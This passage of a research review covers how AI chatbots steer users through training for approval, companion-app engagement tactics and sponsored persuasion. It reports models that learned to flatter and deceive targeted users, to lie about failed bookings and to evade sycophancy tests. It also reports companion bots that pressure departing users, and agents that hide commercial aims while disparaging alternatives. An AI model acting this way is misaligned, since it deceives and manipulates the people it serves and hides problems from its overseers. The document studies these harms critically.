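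These results come from the summer of 2024, when Biden was still a candidate, and from models that companies have since replaced. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested a less obviously political use. Their 1,912 participants, chosen to resemble the US population, read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Some read text from Wikipedia and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

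| What people read | Average opinion (1 = very conservative, 5 = very liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia readers, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default summary | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a liberal view | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a conservative view | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, and the result is fragile. Shu and colleagues also analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. They found no significant effect of the default summaries in any of the three groups, and further analysis moderately supported there being no effect. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the study, one of the researchers calls the effects modest but says they could add up for frequent users. The experiment measured opinions only once, straight after the reading, so it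 can't show whether the effects add up.

The same team reported in *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) that people remembered more facts from AI summaries than from Wikipedia articles. A summary can do what the reader asked for and still favour one side, like the meal plan with the sponsored sauce.

### Whether unintended lean is covert persuasion

When a model favours one side by accident, nobody has a purpose to hide. Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation requires intention, so by that account the default summaries do not manipulate anyone. But readers can't see how a summary might sway them, because it doesn't show which facts it leaves out or how else it might have described a strike. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion" and note that even a system's developers may be unaware of it.

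A search engine or writing assistant can covertly persuade users even if its bias towards one side is accidental. The company's responsibility changes once it has measured the bias. If it then leaves the bias in place without considering whether users get a fair picture, the influence would count as manipulative under Michael Klenk's test of carelessness.

### Neutral compared with what

In Shu's experiment, GPT-4o's readers ended up more liberal than Wikipedia's. One could also say that Wikipedia left its readers more conservative than GPT-4o did. Calling the difference a bias in GPT-4o assumes that Wikipedia is neutral, which the experiment didn't test.

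Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds* describes a comparison of 17,790 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia of Elon Musk's company xAI. The researchers found ideological differences in the sources the two cite. A summary that seems liberal with one encyclopedia as the baseline might seem more or less liberal with the other.

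Equal time is another possible standard, and it worked in the search experiments because there were two candidates and 15 pages in favour of each, though by the researchers' own measure the alternating list leaned slightly towards Cameron. Equal time also works badly for factual questions. If one candidate's plan would cost twice as much as the other's, an accurate answer won't present the plans as alike, and voters who read it may have good reason to change their minds.

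The average voter is a third possible baseline. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 LLMs with American legislators, judges and a national sample of voters. The models looked moderate overall, but only because strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. Users ask about one topic at a time, so the overall average is a poor guide to the slant of any one answer. In a preregistered experiment, voters who discussed an issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards its position on average.

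People may not want neutrality. Some of Potter and colleagues' participants said they would rather talk to a chatbot with a point of view. The team also showed that adjusting a model's internal workings could reduce its lean, but did not settle whether this would make it less capable in other ways.

Measurements of a chatbot's political lean also go out of date as versions change. *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the version of 1 March 2023 scored 2.8% right-wing on a test where earlier research, mainly with the version of 9 January, had found about 30% left-wing. By May the January version was no longer available to check. The 2025 comparison of 43 models and the 2026 study of GPT-4o also describe particular versions, so neither can establish how far, or in which direction, the chatbots of late 2026 lean.

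## Steering that comes from training for approval and engagement, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can't yet say which part of training gives many chatbots their default political lean, but they can more easily trace the effect of training a model to please its users. Some users reward flattery, and others keep coming back because they have grown dependent on a chatbot. Training strengthens whatever behavior produced those reactions, so a model can end up steering people even though nobody intended it to.

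### How approval turns into steering

Chatbot companies collect user ratings, such as a thumbs-up, and track how long people stay and whether they return. Developers can use either kind of data as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more common regardless of why they pleased users.

Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot that they plan to leave their jobs and open a restaurant. The model can reply candidly that the rent is too high, or it can call the plan brilliant. Most people want to know about the rent, but 100 of them mainly want encouragement. With invented approval rates, the thumbs-ups look like this:

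| How the model replies | 900 users who want advice | 100 users who want encouragement | Total thumbs-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidly to everyone | 630 (70%) | 30 (30%) | 660 |
| With flattery to everyone | 540 (60%) | 90 (90%) | 630 |
| Candidly to the 900, with flattery to the 100 | 630 (70%) | 90 (90%) | 720 |

A model that had to treat everyone alike would do better by being candid. A model that could treat people differently would do best by flattering only the 100 people. It could do this if they wrote differently from the rest, for example by mentioning that nobody else believes in them.

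Training can produce this result without a plan. Suppose the model starts by flattering half of each group, and developers train it to imitate only the replies that earned a thumbs-up. Among the 100, 45 of the 50 people it flatters approve, compared with 15 of the 50 who get candid replies. Flattery makes up 45 of the 60 approved replies, or 75%. If the model copies that proportion, flattery rises to 90% in the second round and 96% in the third. Among the other 900, it falls from 50% to 39% over the same three rounds. Real training methods are more complicated, but they also make approved replies more common.

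If developers rewarded return visits instead, training would likewise favour whatever brought people back, whether that was good advice or dependence. Neither reward accounts for the restaurant being unable to pay its rent a year later.

### Training on simulated users

A system can have an incentive to influence people without acting on it, as Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would act on one. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other LLMs played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They used four kinds of conversation:

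- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or theft, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks.
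- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. At first every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users "gameable", so that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice. The gameable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or over-dependent, which made them easier to identify, but Williams and colleagues report that the model also targeted them without that hint.

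Standard tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the retrained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the retrained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead nudged users away from booking at all.

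The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches an answer, so it is weak evidence of intent.

This early experiment used only simulated users. The researchers decided what those users would reward, so the experiment shows that training can exploit such preferences but not how many people have them. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. More recent evidence comes from real products, beginning with a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew less than six months after this result.

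### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

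The update introduced a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

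The company's usual tests gave good results before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, whose approval had also helped to train the model. The model in the restaurant example would pass the same check, because flattering the right 100 people raises its overall approval.

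In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people later regret listening to flattery. It may help less with people who depend on the chatbot, since they could stay satisfied for a long time. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to hold back a model whose behaviour seemed wrong, even if users rated it well.

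This is strong evidence that approval from real users can hide a problem. The evidence that the thumbs ratings caused the problem is weaker because it rests on the company's own preliminary analysis. The company didn't publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the ratings, or an estimate of how many people changed a belief or decision because of the update.

### Goodbyes on companion apps

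Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or sources of emotional support. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of real conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from about 12% to 23%, and it was higher in longer conversations.

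The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Two of them read every reply and looked for six tactics:

- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user would miss
- implying that the chatbot would suffer if the user left
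- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye
- describing the user as physically unable to leave, as in "grabs you by the arm"

| App | Goodbyes that drew a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper emphasises the average for the first five apps, 37.4%. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers it to about 31%. The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but they had devised the categories themselves. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, which friends often do too, so a narrower definition of manipulation would give a lower count.

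De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms actively exploit the moment when users say goodbye. Their audit can't show why the apps replied as they did. A company might have rewarded its model for long conversations or told it to keep people talking. The model might also have imitated clingy characters from fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and some may be possessive because their creators wanted them to be. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to establish that the business model explains the gap.

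An experiment with 1,161 American adults tested whether such replies work. Participants talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then chose a goodbye message. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after the neutral farewell and for between 42 and 98 seconds after the manipulative replies.

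The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent 3.6 more messages on average, compared with 0.2 after the neutral farewell. The paper's headline claim of up to 14 times more engagement fits the message count better than the time spent, which rose about sixfold.

The "one more thing" reply made people curious, while more forceful replies tended to provoke anger and short retorts. Enjoyment wasn't what kept people in the conversation. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of those people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it.

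The comparison probably exaggerates how manipulative the most effective reply was. Jessie's neutral farewell ended the conversation, whereas "one more thing" invited a question, as it would if a friend said it. A follow-up experiment found that this reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't seem to require an emotional bond. Neither experiment followed people after the session, and an extra minute of conversation doesn't show that they became dependent.

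In the last experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and imagined using the app. They rated all five manipulative replies as more manipulative than a neutral one. Replies in which the chatbot begged or grabbed the user made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or warn others about it, but the "one more thing" reply did not. People therefore didn't always object to a tactic they recognised. A company that rewarded its model for the time users spent in the app might get few complaints about the reply that held people longest.

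### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contain

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The team came from the University of Toronto, the ACS Research Group and Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, Claude models classified the conversations and summarised the patterns.

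The researchers call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it moves someone towards inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of harm, from none to severe:

- **Reality distortion** is severe when the AI confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information. This occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.
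- **Value judgement distortion** is severe when a user systematically hands moral judgements over to the AI.
- **Action distortion** is severe when a user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI.

Severe cases of the last two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

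The researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had done something that conflicted with their values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

In cases of reality distortion, the AI usually agreed with something false that the user already suspected, and seldom invented the belief itself. In one pattern, people who thought they were under surveillance asked whether they were crazy, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". This resembles flattery, as when a model agrees that a user's restaurant idea is brilliant.

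The team also analysed more than 500,000 conversations users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, probably because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. Ratings are therefore least useful as a warning when people don't realise they have been misled.

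These ratings support but don't prove a central assumption of the restaurant example. People who ask whether a partner is lying to them may give more thumbs-ups than people whose code doesn't work. To know whether users prefer the harmful replies, researchers would have to give similar people a more careful answer to the same question and compare the ratings.

The effect on training is also less clear than the ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts human judgements and supplies the reward in training. It had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices contained about as many disempowering answers as a random selection would have, so it neither strongly encouraged such answers, as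 thumbs-ups alone might, nor discouraged them.

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the trend. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the new models to explain it fully. Users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer mistakes, people also have fewer reasons to rate ordinary conversations, which would make troubled ones a larger share of the sample.

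The study can't establish how much harm Claude caused. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether a user would have believed the same conspiracy theory or sent an equally regrettable message without Claude. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, and would have missed someone who regretted a decision the next day but never mentioned it to Claude. The study's rates of actual harm are therefore probably underestimates.

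Classification errors could make the rates too high or too low. More than 95% of the automated ratings came within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale the classifier could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones, which matters because severe cases are so rare. Anthropic also chose what to measure in its own product. It has acknowledged that studies by AI companies "often answer the lab's questions", and says it has let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude data in a pilot programme.

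### Harmless persuasion data and harmful topics

Even without rewards from users, a model can become more inclined to persuade. Developers sometimes fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of a particular task. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model fine-tuned to persuade people about harmless subjects would also try to persuade them about harmful ones.

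The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on an existing collection of arguments about topics that don't sharply divide people. They first removed the 280 arguments that were deliberately deceptive, which left 1,014. They then tested the model without instructing it to persuade anyone. A simulated user told the model that they doubted a claim, and another LLM judged whether the model tried to convince them of it.

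| Type of claim | Attempts before fine-tuning | Attempts after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |

In one test, the user said kidnapping and torture were wrong. The original model agreed, but the fine-tuned model replied that such measures might sometimes be necessary to prevent greater harm. The fine-tuned model often took a firm side, while the original usually gave balanced answers, so fine-tuning may have taught the model to argue about any subject.

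The increase for conspiracy theories is large. The smaller increases are less certain, because the researchers fine-tuned one model on one set of arguments and didn't report how much the results might vary by chance. The test had 600 claims of six types, so if each type had 100, the 4% for plainly harmful acts would represent only four claims. The researchers measured attempts to persuade, so the results don't show whether the model would have convinced anyone.

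Chang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers find a pattern in the model's internal calculations that goes with a trait, then strengthen it while the model writes. The team did this for evil, sycophancy, making things up and persuasion. The number of persuasion attempts rose slightly for some types of claim and fell for others, and the model never argued for plainly harmful acts. By contrast, fine-tuning the model on examples of evil replies raised attempts to argue for such acts from 0% to 82%.

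Training on harmless arguments is the more realistic case, because a company is far more likely to train a model to recommend running shoes than to be malicious. If the company then tests the model only on questions about shoes, it won't find out whether the model has also become more likely to argue for a conspiracy theory.

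## Advertising and selling inside chatbot answers, 2023 to 2026

Training can lead a chatbot to steer its users unintentionally, but advertisers want to influence people, and since 2023 several large AI companies have begun selling them access to chatbot users. A labelled advertisement can appear beside an answer, or the chatbot can promote a product within the answer, as in the invented meal plan with the sponsored sauce. OpenAI, which has described its advertising in detail, says it keeps advertisements separate from answers. Most of the experiments tested promotion within answers, so they show what chatbots can get shoppers to do, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT promotes products this way.

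### Advertisements beside the answer

Microsoft started running advertisements in Bing Chat, now called Copilot, in 2023, according to *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026). Meta uses people's exchanges with its AI tools to choose which advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Google brought advertising to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. It had extended this to eleven more countries by December, as *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) notes.

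OpenAI published its advertising principles in January 2026 and began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains how the system works. ChatGPT writes its answer, and a separate system chooses a labelled advertisement to go below it. That system considers the conversation, the content of the advertisement and the advertiser's bid. It can also use past chats and ChatGPT's memory of the user if the user has personalisation turned on. By default, the model that writes the answers can't see the advertisements, and advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks.

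Only people on ChatGPT's free and low-cost Go plans see advertisements. OpenAI says it does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. It doesn't accept political advertising. It also says it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend on it, which would guard against the tactics companion apps use when people say goodbye.

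OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) includes an illustration much like the meal plan. A user gets advice on planning a shared meal, and a sponsored card for an enchilada kit appears below it. The user can see who is selling and what they are selling. If the separation between ads and answers works as OpenAI describes, the grocer's money hasn't changed the advice.

The business has grown quickly. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put its advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

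In March the company said, without giving figures, that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. A low dismissal rate may also mean that people didn't notice them. The blog post *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* doubts that a grey background and the word "Sponsored" provide much visual separation, and notes that Google's search advertisements gradually lost their coloured background.

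The blogger Manton Reece (2026) worries more about incentives, because a company that earns money from advertisements will find it hard not to optimise for more of them. OpenAI has been testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers since September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it is exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with ChatGPT's users. The phrase recalls native advertising, but OpenAI has not said that it will let advertisers change answers.

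### Where readers prefer the advertisement

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested whether people mind where an advertisement appears. For each of 258 conversations, they placed a matching advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared two versions at a time and said which they preferred overall, which seemed more trustworthy and which advertisement they would be more likely to click. The team collected 18,576 of these judgements.

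The table turns the overall preferences into scores that add up to 1. If people had no preference, each position would score 0.25.

| Position of the advertisement | With a "Sponsored" label | Without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Early in the answer | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Late in the answer | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| After the answer | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Readers liked a labelled advertisement best after the answer, where they also thought they would be most likely to click on it. OpenAI usually places advertisements there, which may suit both readers and advertisers. Readers preferred an unlabelled advertisement late in the answer, where it interrupted them less, although they expected to click on it less there.

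The preference results are a poor reason for a company to blend unlabelled advertisements into its answers, because the questions told people that both versions contained an advertisement and nobody could choose an answer without one. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 64.6% called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. Many respondents worried about hidden advertising in particular.

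Xu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model first writes an answer without advertising. The company then inserts advertisements between the answer's paragraphs, using wording that advertisers submitted in advance. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, so they don't need to see what a user has written. The company can check each advertisement for false claims and label it, and the answer's sentences and their order stay the same.

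### Promotion woven into the answer

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that mixed advertising into its answers. It looked like ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's models. The system identified the topic of each request, profiled the user from the conversation and picked a relevant product for the chatbot to mention in its answer. For instance, someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might see a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app.

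The team gave 179 people everyday tasks to do with one of three chatbots. One showed no advertisements, one showed unlabelled advertisements and one showed labelled advertisements. None of the participants knew that the experiment was about advertising. In the labelled group, 49.15% didn't notice any advertisements. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 30 people out of 60, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 62%. Very few people clicked on the notice in the bottom right-hand corner of the screen, and several asked the chatbot about the advertising instead.

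Adding the advertisements slightly lowered the chatbot's scores on standard tests, by about 2% on some tests according to the paper and by 3% to 4% on many tasks according to Tang and Shin's later article. Yet people rated the unlabelled advertising answers as more credible and more helpful than ordinary ones. When the advertisements were labelled, people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that labelled its advertisements would therefore get worse ratings than one that hid them, at least from users who never found out.

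Tang and Shin say the advertisements also influenced people's choices. Their evidence is that many participants said so and some described having "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot. Comparing what people chose would be better evidence.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) made that comparison in two preregistered experiments, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States and asked each to choose a book to receive afterwards. The catalogue had 5,495 real Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40.

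A computer picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", although no publisher had paid. Sponsored books were therefore as good as the others on average, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

Some people used an ordinary search engine that put two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten. The rest described what they wanted to a chatbot, which searched the catalogue and showed them books in a row they could swipe through. Each chatbot ran on one of five models, assigned at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235b.

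| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Excess over search, in percentage points | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | – | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 4.4 | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 38.8 | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 33.1 | 35.1% |
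| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 18.3 | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference, and the 4.4-point gap could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 points compared with the neutral chatbot, although both had the same layout and put the same kind of books first. The five models did not differ significantly from one another in any condition.

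To measure detection, Salvi and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the chatbot had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the named books that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuading chatbot without labels reported any bias, but those who did identified the sponsored books with 80.1% accuracy.

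People who reported bias in the search engine were right only 24.4% of the time, little better than guessing. Some of them may have said yes because the question led them to expect bias.

### A dollar instead of the book

Salvi's team also tested whether people valued the books they had been talked into choosing. Participants could keep their book or take $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and no difference between groups was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction, because people who merely went along with a suggestion should have been more likely to take the money.

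The participants also had little at stake. About two-thirds of them preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost about seven, so most can't have cared much which book they got. People may be easier to steer when they care so little. Someone choosing a car or a mortgage has more reason to question the chatbot's advice.

The researchers then told everyone about the experiment and which books had been sponsored, and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group (which could be chance), 3.2 points in the neutral chatbot group, and about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups. Roughly a third of people had first chosen the book, so a 5-point drop means about one in seven of them changed their minds. The rest still wanted the book, which isn't irrational, since a sponsored book can still be good.

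Salvi's team could not supply the e-books and paid people the price of their book instead. They discovered the problem only after collecting the data, so everyone made their choices expecting to receive an e-book.

### What concealment cost the persuader

The chatbot instructed to hide its persuasion sold fewer books than the one without that instruction. Its advantage over search was 18.3 points, compared with 38.8 for the other chatbot, a reduction of 20.5 points, or 53%. Concealment also reduced detection accuracy from 17.9% to 9.5%, a 47% drop.

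A seller interested only in immediate sales would have no reason to conceal the promotion, because more than three-quarters of people noticed nothing even when the chatbot promoted books freely. A company that feared journalists, regulators or angry customers might choose concealment, which still increased sponsored choices by much more than top placement did.

Labels reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect less than concealment did. People in the labelled group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw "Sponsored" beside each of those books. They chose a sponsored book 5.7 percentage points less often, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the formula for notices, n × r is the share of the effect that a notice removes, and here it was about 0.15 (5.7 of 38.8 points). The published margins of error are consistent with a share anywhere from zero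 to about a third. The search-engine alerts that Epstein and Robertson tested removed shares of 0.43 and 0.65.

Those alerts seemed to work partly because they were specific, but the labels on the books were just as specific. One difference is that the chatbot kept promoting the labelled books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book without realising that the enthusiastic description beside it was part of the promotion. Detection accuracy in this group was 35.1%, even though the labels had told people exactly which books to name, which fits that explanation. Some people may also have understood this and wanted the book anyway.

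The comparison with the labelled group has a weakness because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the study's two rounds. They ran the search, neutral and openly persuading conditions in January 2026 and the labelled and concealed conditions in February. They recruited people in the same way for both rounds. A difference between the two samples is unlikely to explain the 20-point drop with concealment, but it could hide or exaggerate an effect as small as 5.7 points.

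### Playing down the alternatives

Salvi's team compared how the chatbots described sponsored and unsponsored books. The openly persuading chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book in glowing terms. They related sponsored books to the reader's tastes far more often than unsponsored ones, and wrote an average of 67 more words about each. Invented claims were rare but appeared about 3 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books.

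The praise was too widespread to explain why some conversations succeeded and others failed. The successful ones differed mainly in how the chatbot treated the other books. The strongest predictor was the chatbot's tendency to attach doubts and warnings to unsponsored books, which was associated with a 20.9-point higher rate of choosing a sponsored one. Flat, perfunctory descriptions of the unsponsored books came next, at 18.9 points, followed by personal appeals for the sponsored book, at 11.8.

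Readers can discount praise more easily than they can notice neglect. A chatbot can undersell a book using only true statements, and the user would have to know the book already to notice. Readers of *Encounter* had similar trouble noticing the absence of the essay that the magazine turned down.

These figures are correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the instruction to persuade but the models chose their own tactics as each conversation developed. A reader with no firm preference might have given the chatbot more chances to raise doubts about other books, and might also have been easier to persuade whatever it said. An experiment could test whether those doubts changed readers' choices by fixing the descriptions in advance and changing only how the chatbot talked about the alternatives.

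The concealed persuader used all of these tactics less. It almost entirely stopped neglecting the other books and used personal appeals about half as often. Differences in tactics and language statistically accounted for more than 90% of the gap between open and concealed persuasion, though this again doesn't prove that they caused it. The label, by contrast, hardly changed how the models behaved, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

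These results come from one session with one kind of product. Salvi and colleagues think repeated use could either build trust in a chatbot or make people more sceptical. They also point out that a real advertiser would promote books to the readers most likely to want them, which could be more persuasive than choosing sponsored books at random.

### Hidden aims in purchases and personal advice

The sponsored books were no worse than the others. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that tried to talk people into bad choices. Each of the 233 participants read about either three purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that probably didn't exist and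 one with a low initial price but an expensive subscription. The harmful responses to emotional problems included withdrawing and blaming oneself.

People rated the four options, talked to one of three GPT-4o agents for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One agent tried to help. Another had the hidden aim of promoting a particular harmful option, and the third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three had the participant's scores on a short personality test.

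| Agent | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful response to an emotional problem | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (purchases / emotional problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% / 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% / 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% / 9.7% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the purchases. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with a hidden aim, which would reduce the difference from about 33 points to 26.5, still a large effect. People who talked to the neutral agent also switched to the best purchase in 31.7% of cases, compared with about 5% for the other two agents.

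The list of tactics did not make people significantly more likely to switch. A model with a goal apparently generated its own tactics, as the book-selling chatbots did. In the purchases, the list seems to have made the agent more conspicuous, but with about 39 people in each group, a few individuals could account for the difference. The researchers hadn't asked about hidden motives, so other participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Most participants called even the manipulative agents helpful.

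The decisions were hypothetical, the products were unnamed, and participants had no money or friendships at stake. They might have taken more care over a real purchase. To protect people with reported mental or physical health conditions, the researchers excluded them, so the study can't show how people in distress would respond. Even users of the neutral agent often moved to a harmful option, which suggests either that GPT-4o's ordinary advice was sometimes bad or that people disagreed with the researchers about which option was best.

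### Asking for a comparison table

If hidden promotion works by giving the alternatives less attention, users might counter it by asking for an equal comparison. Maier and colleagues tested a version of this defense in May 2026 by repeating experiments by Wu and colleagues. Earlier that year, Wu and colleagues had found that most of 23 models would recommend an expensive flight when a booking site had a sponsorship deal with the airline.

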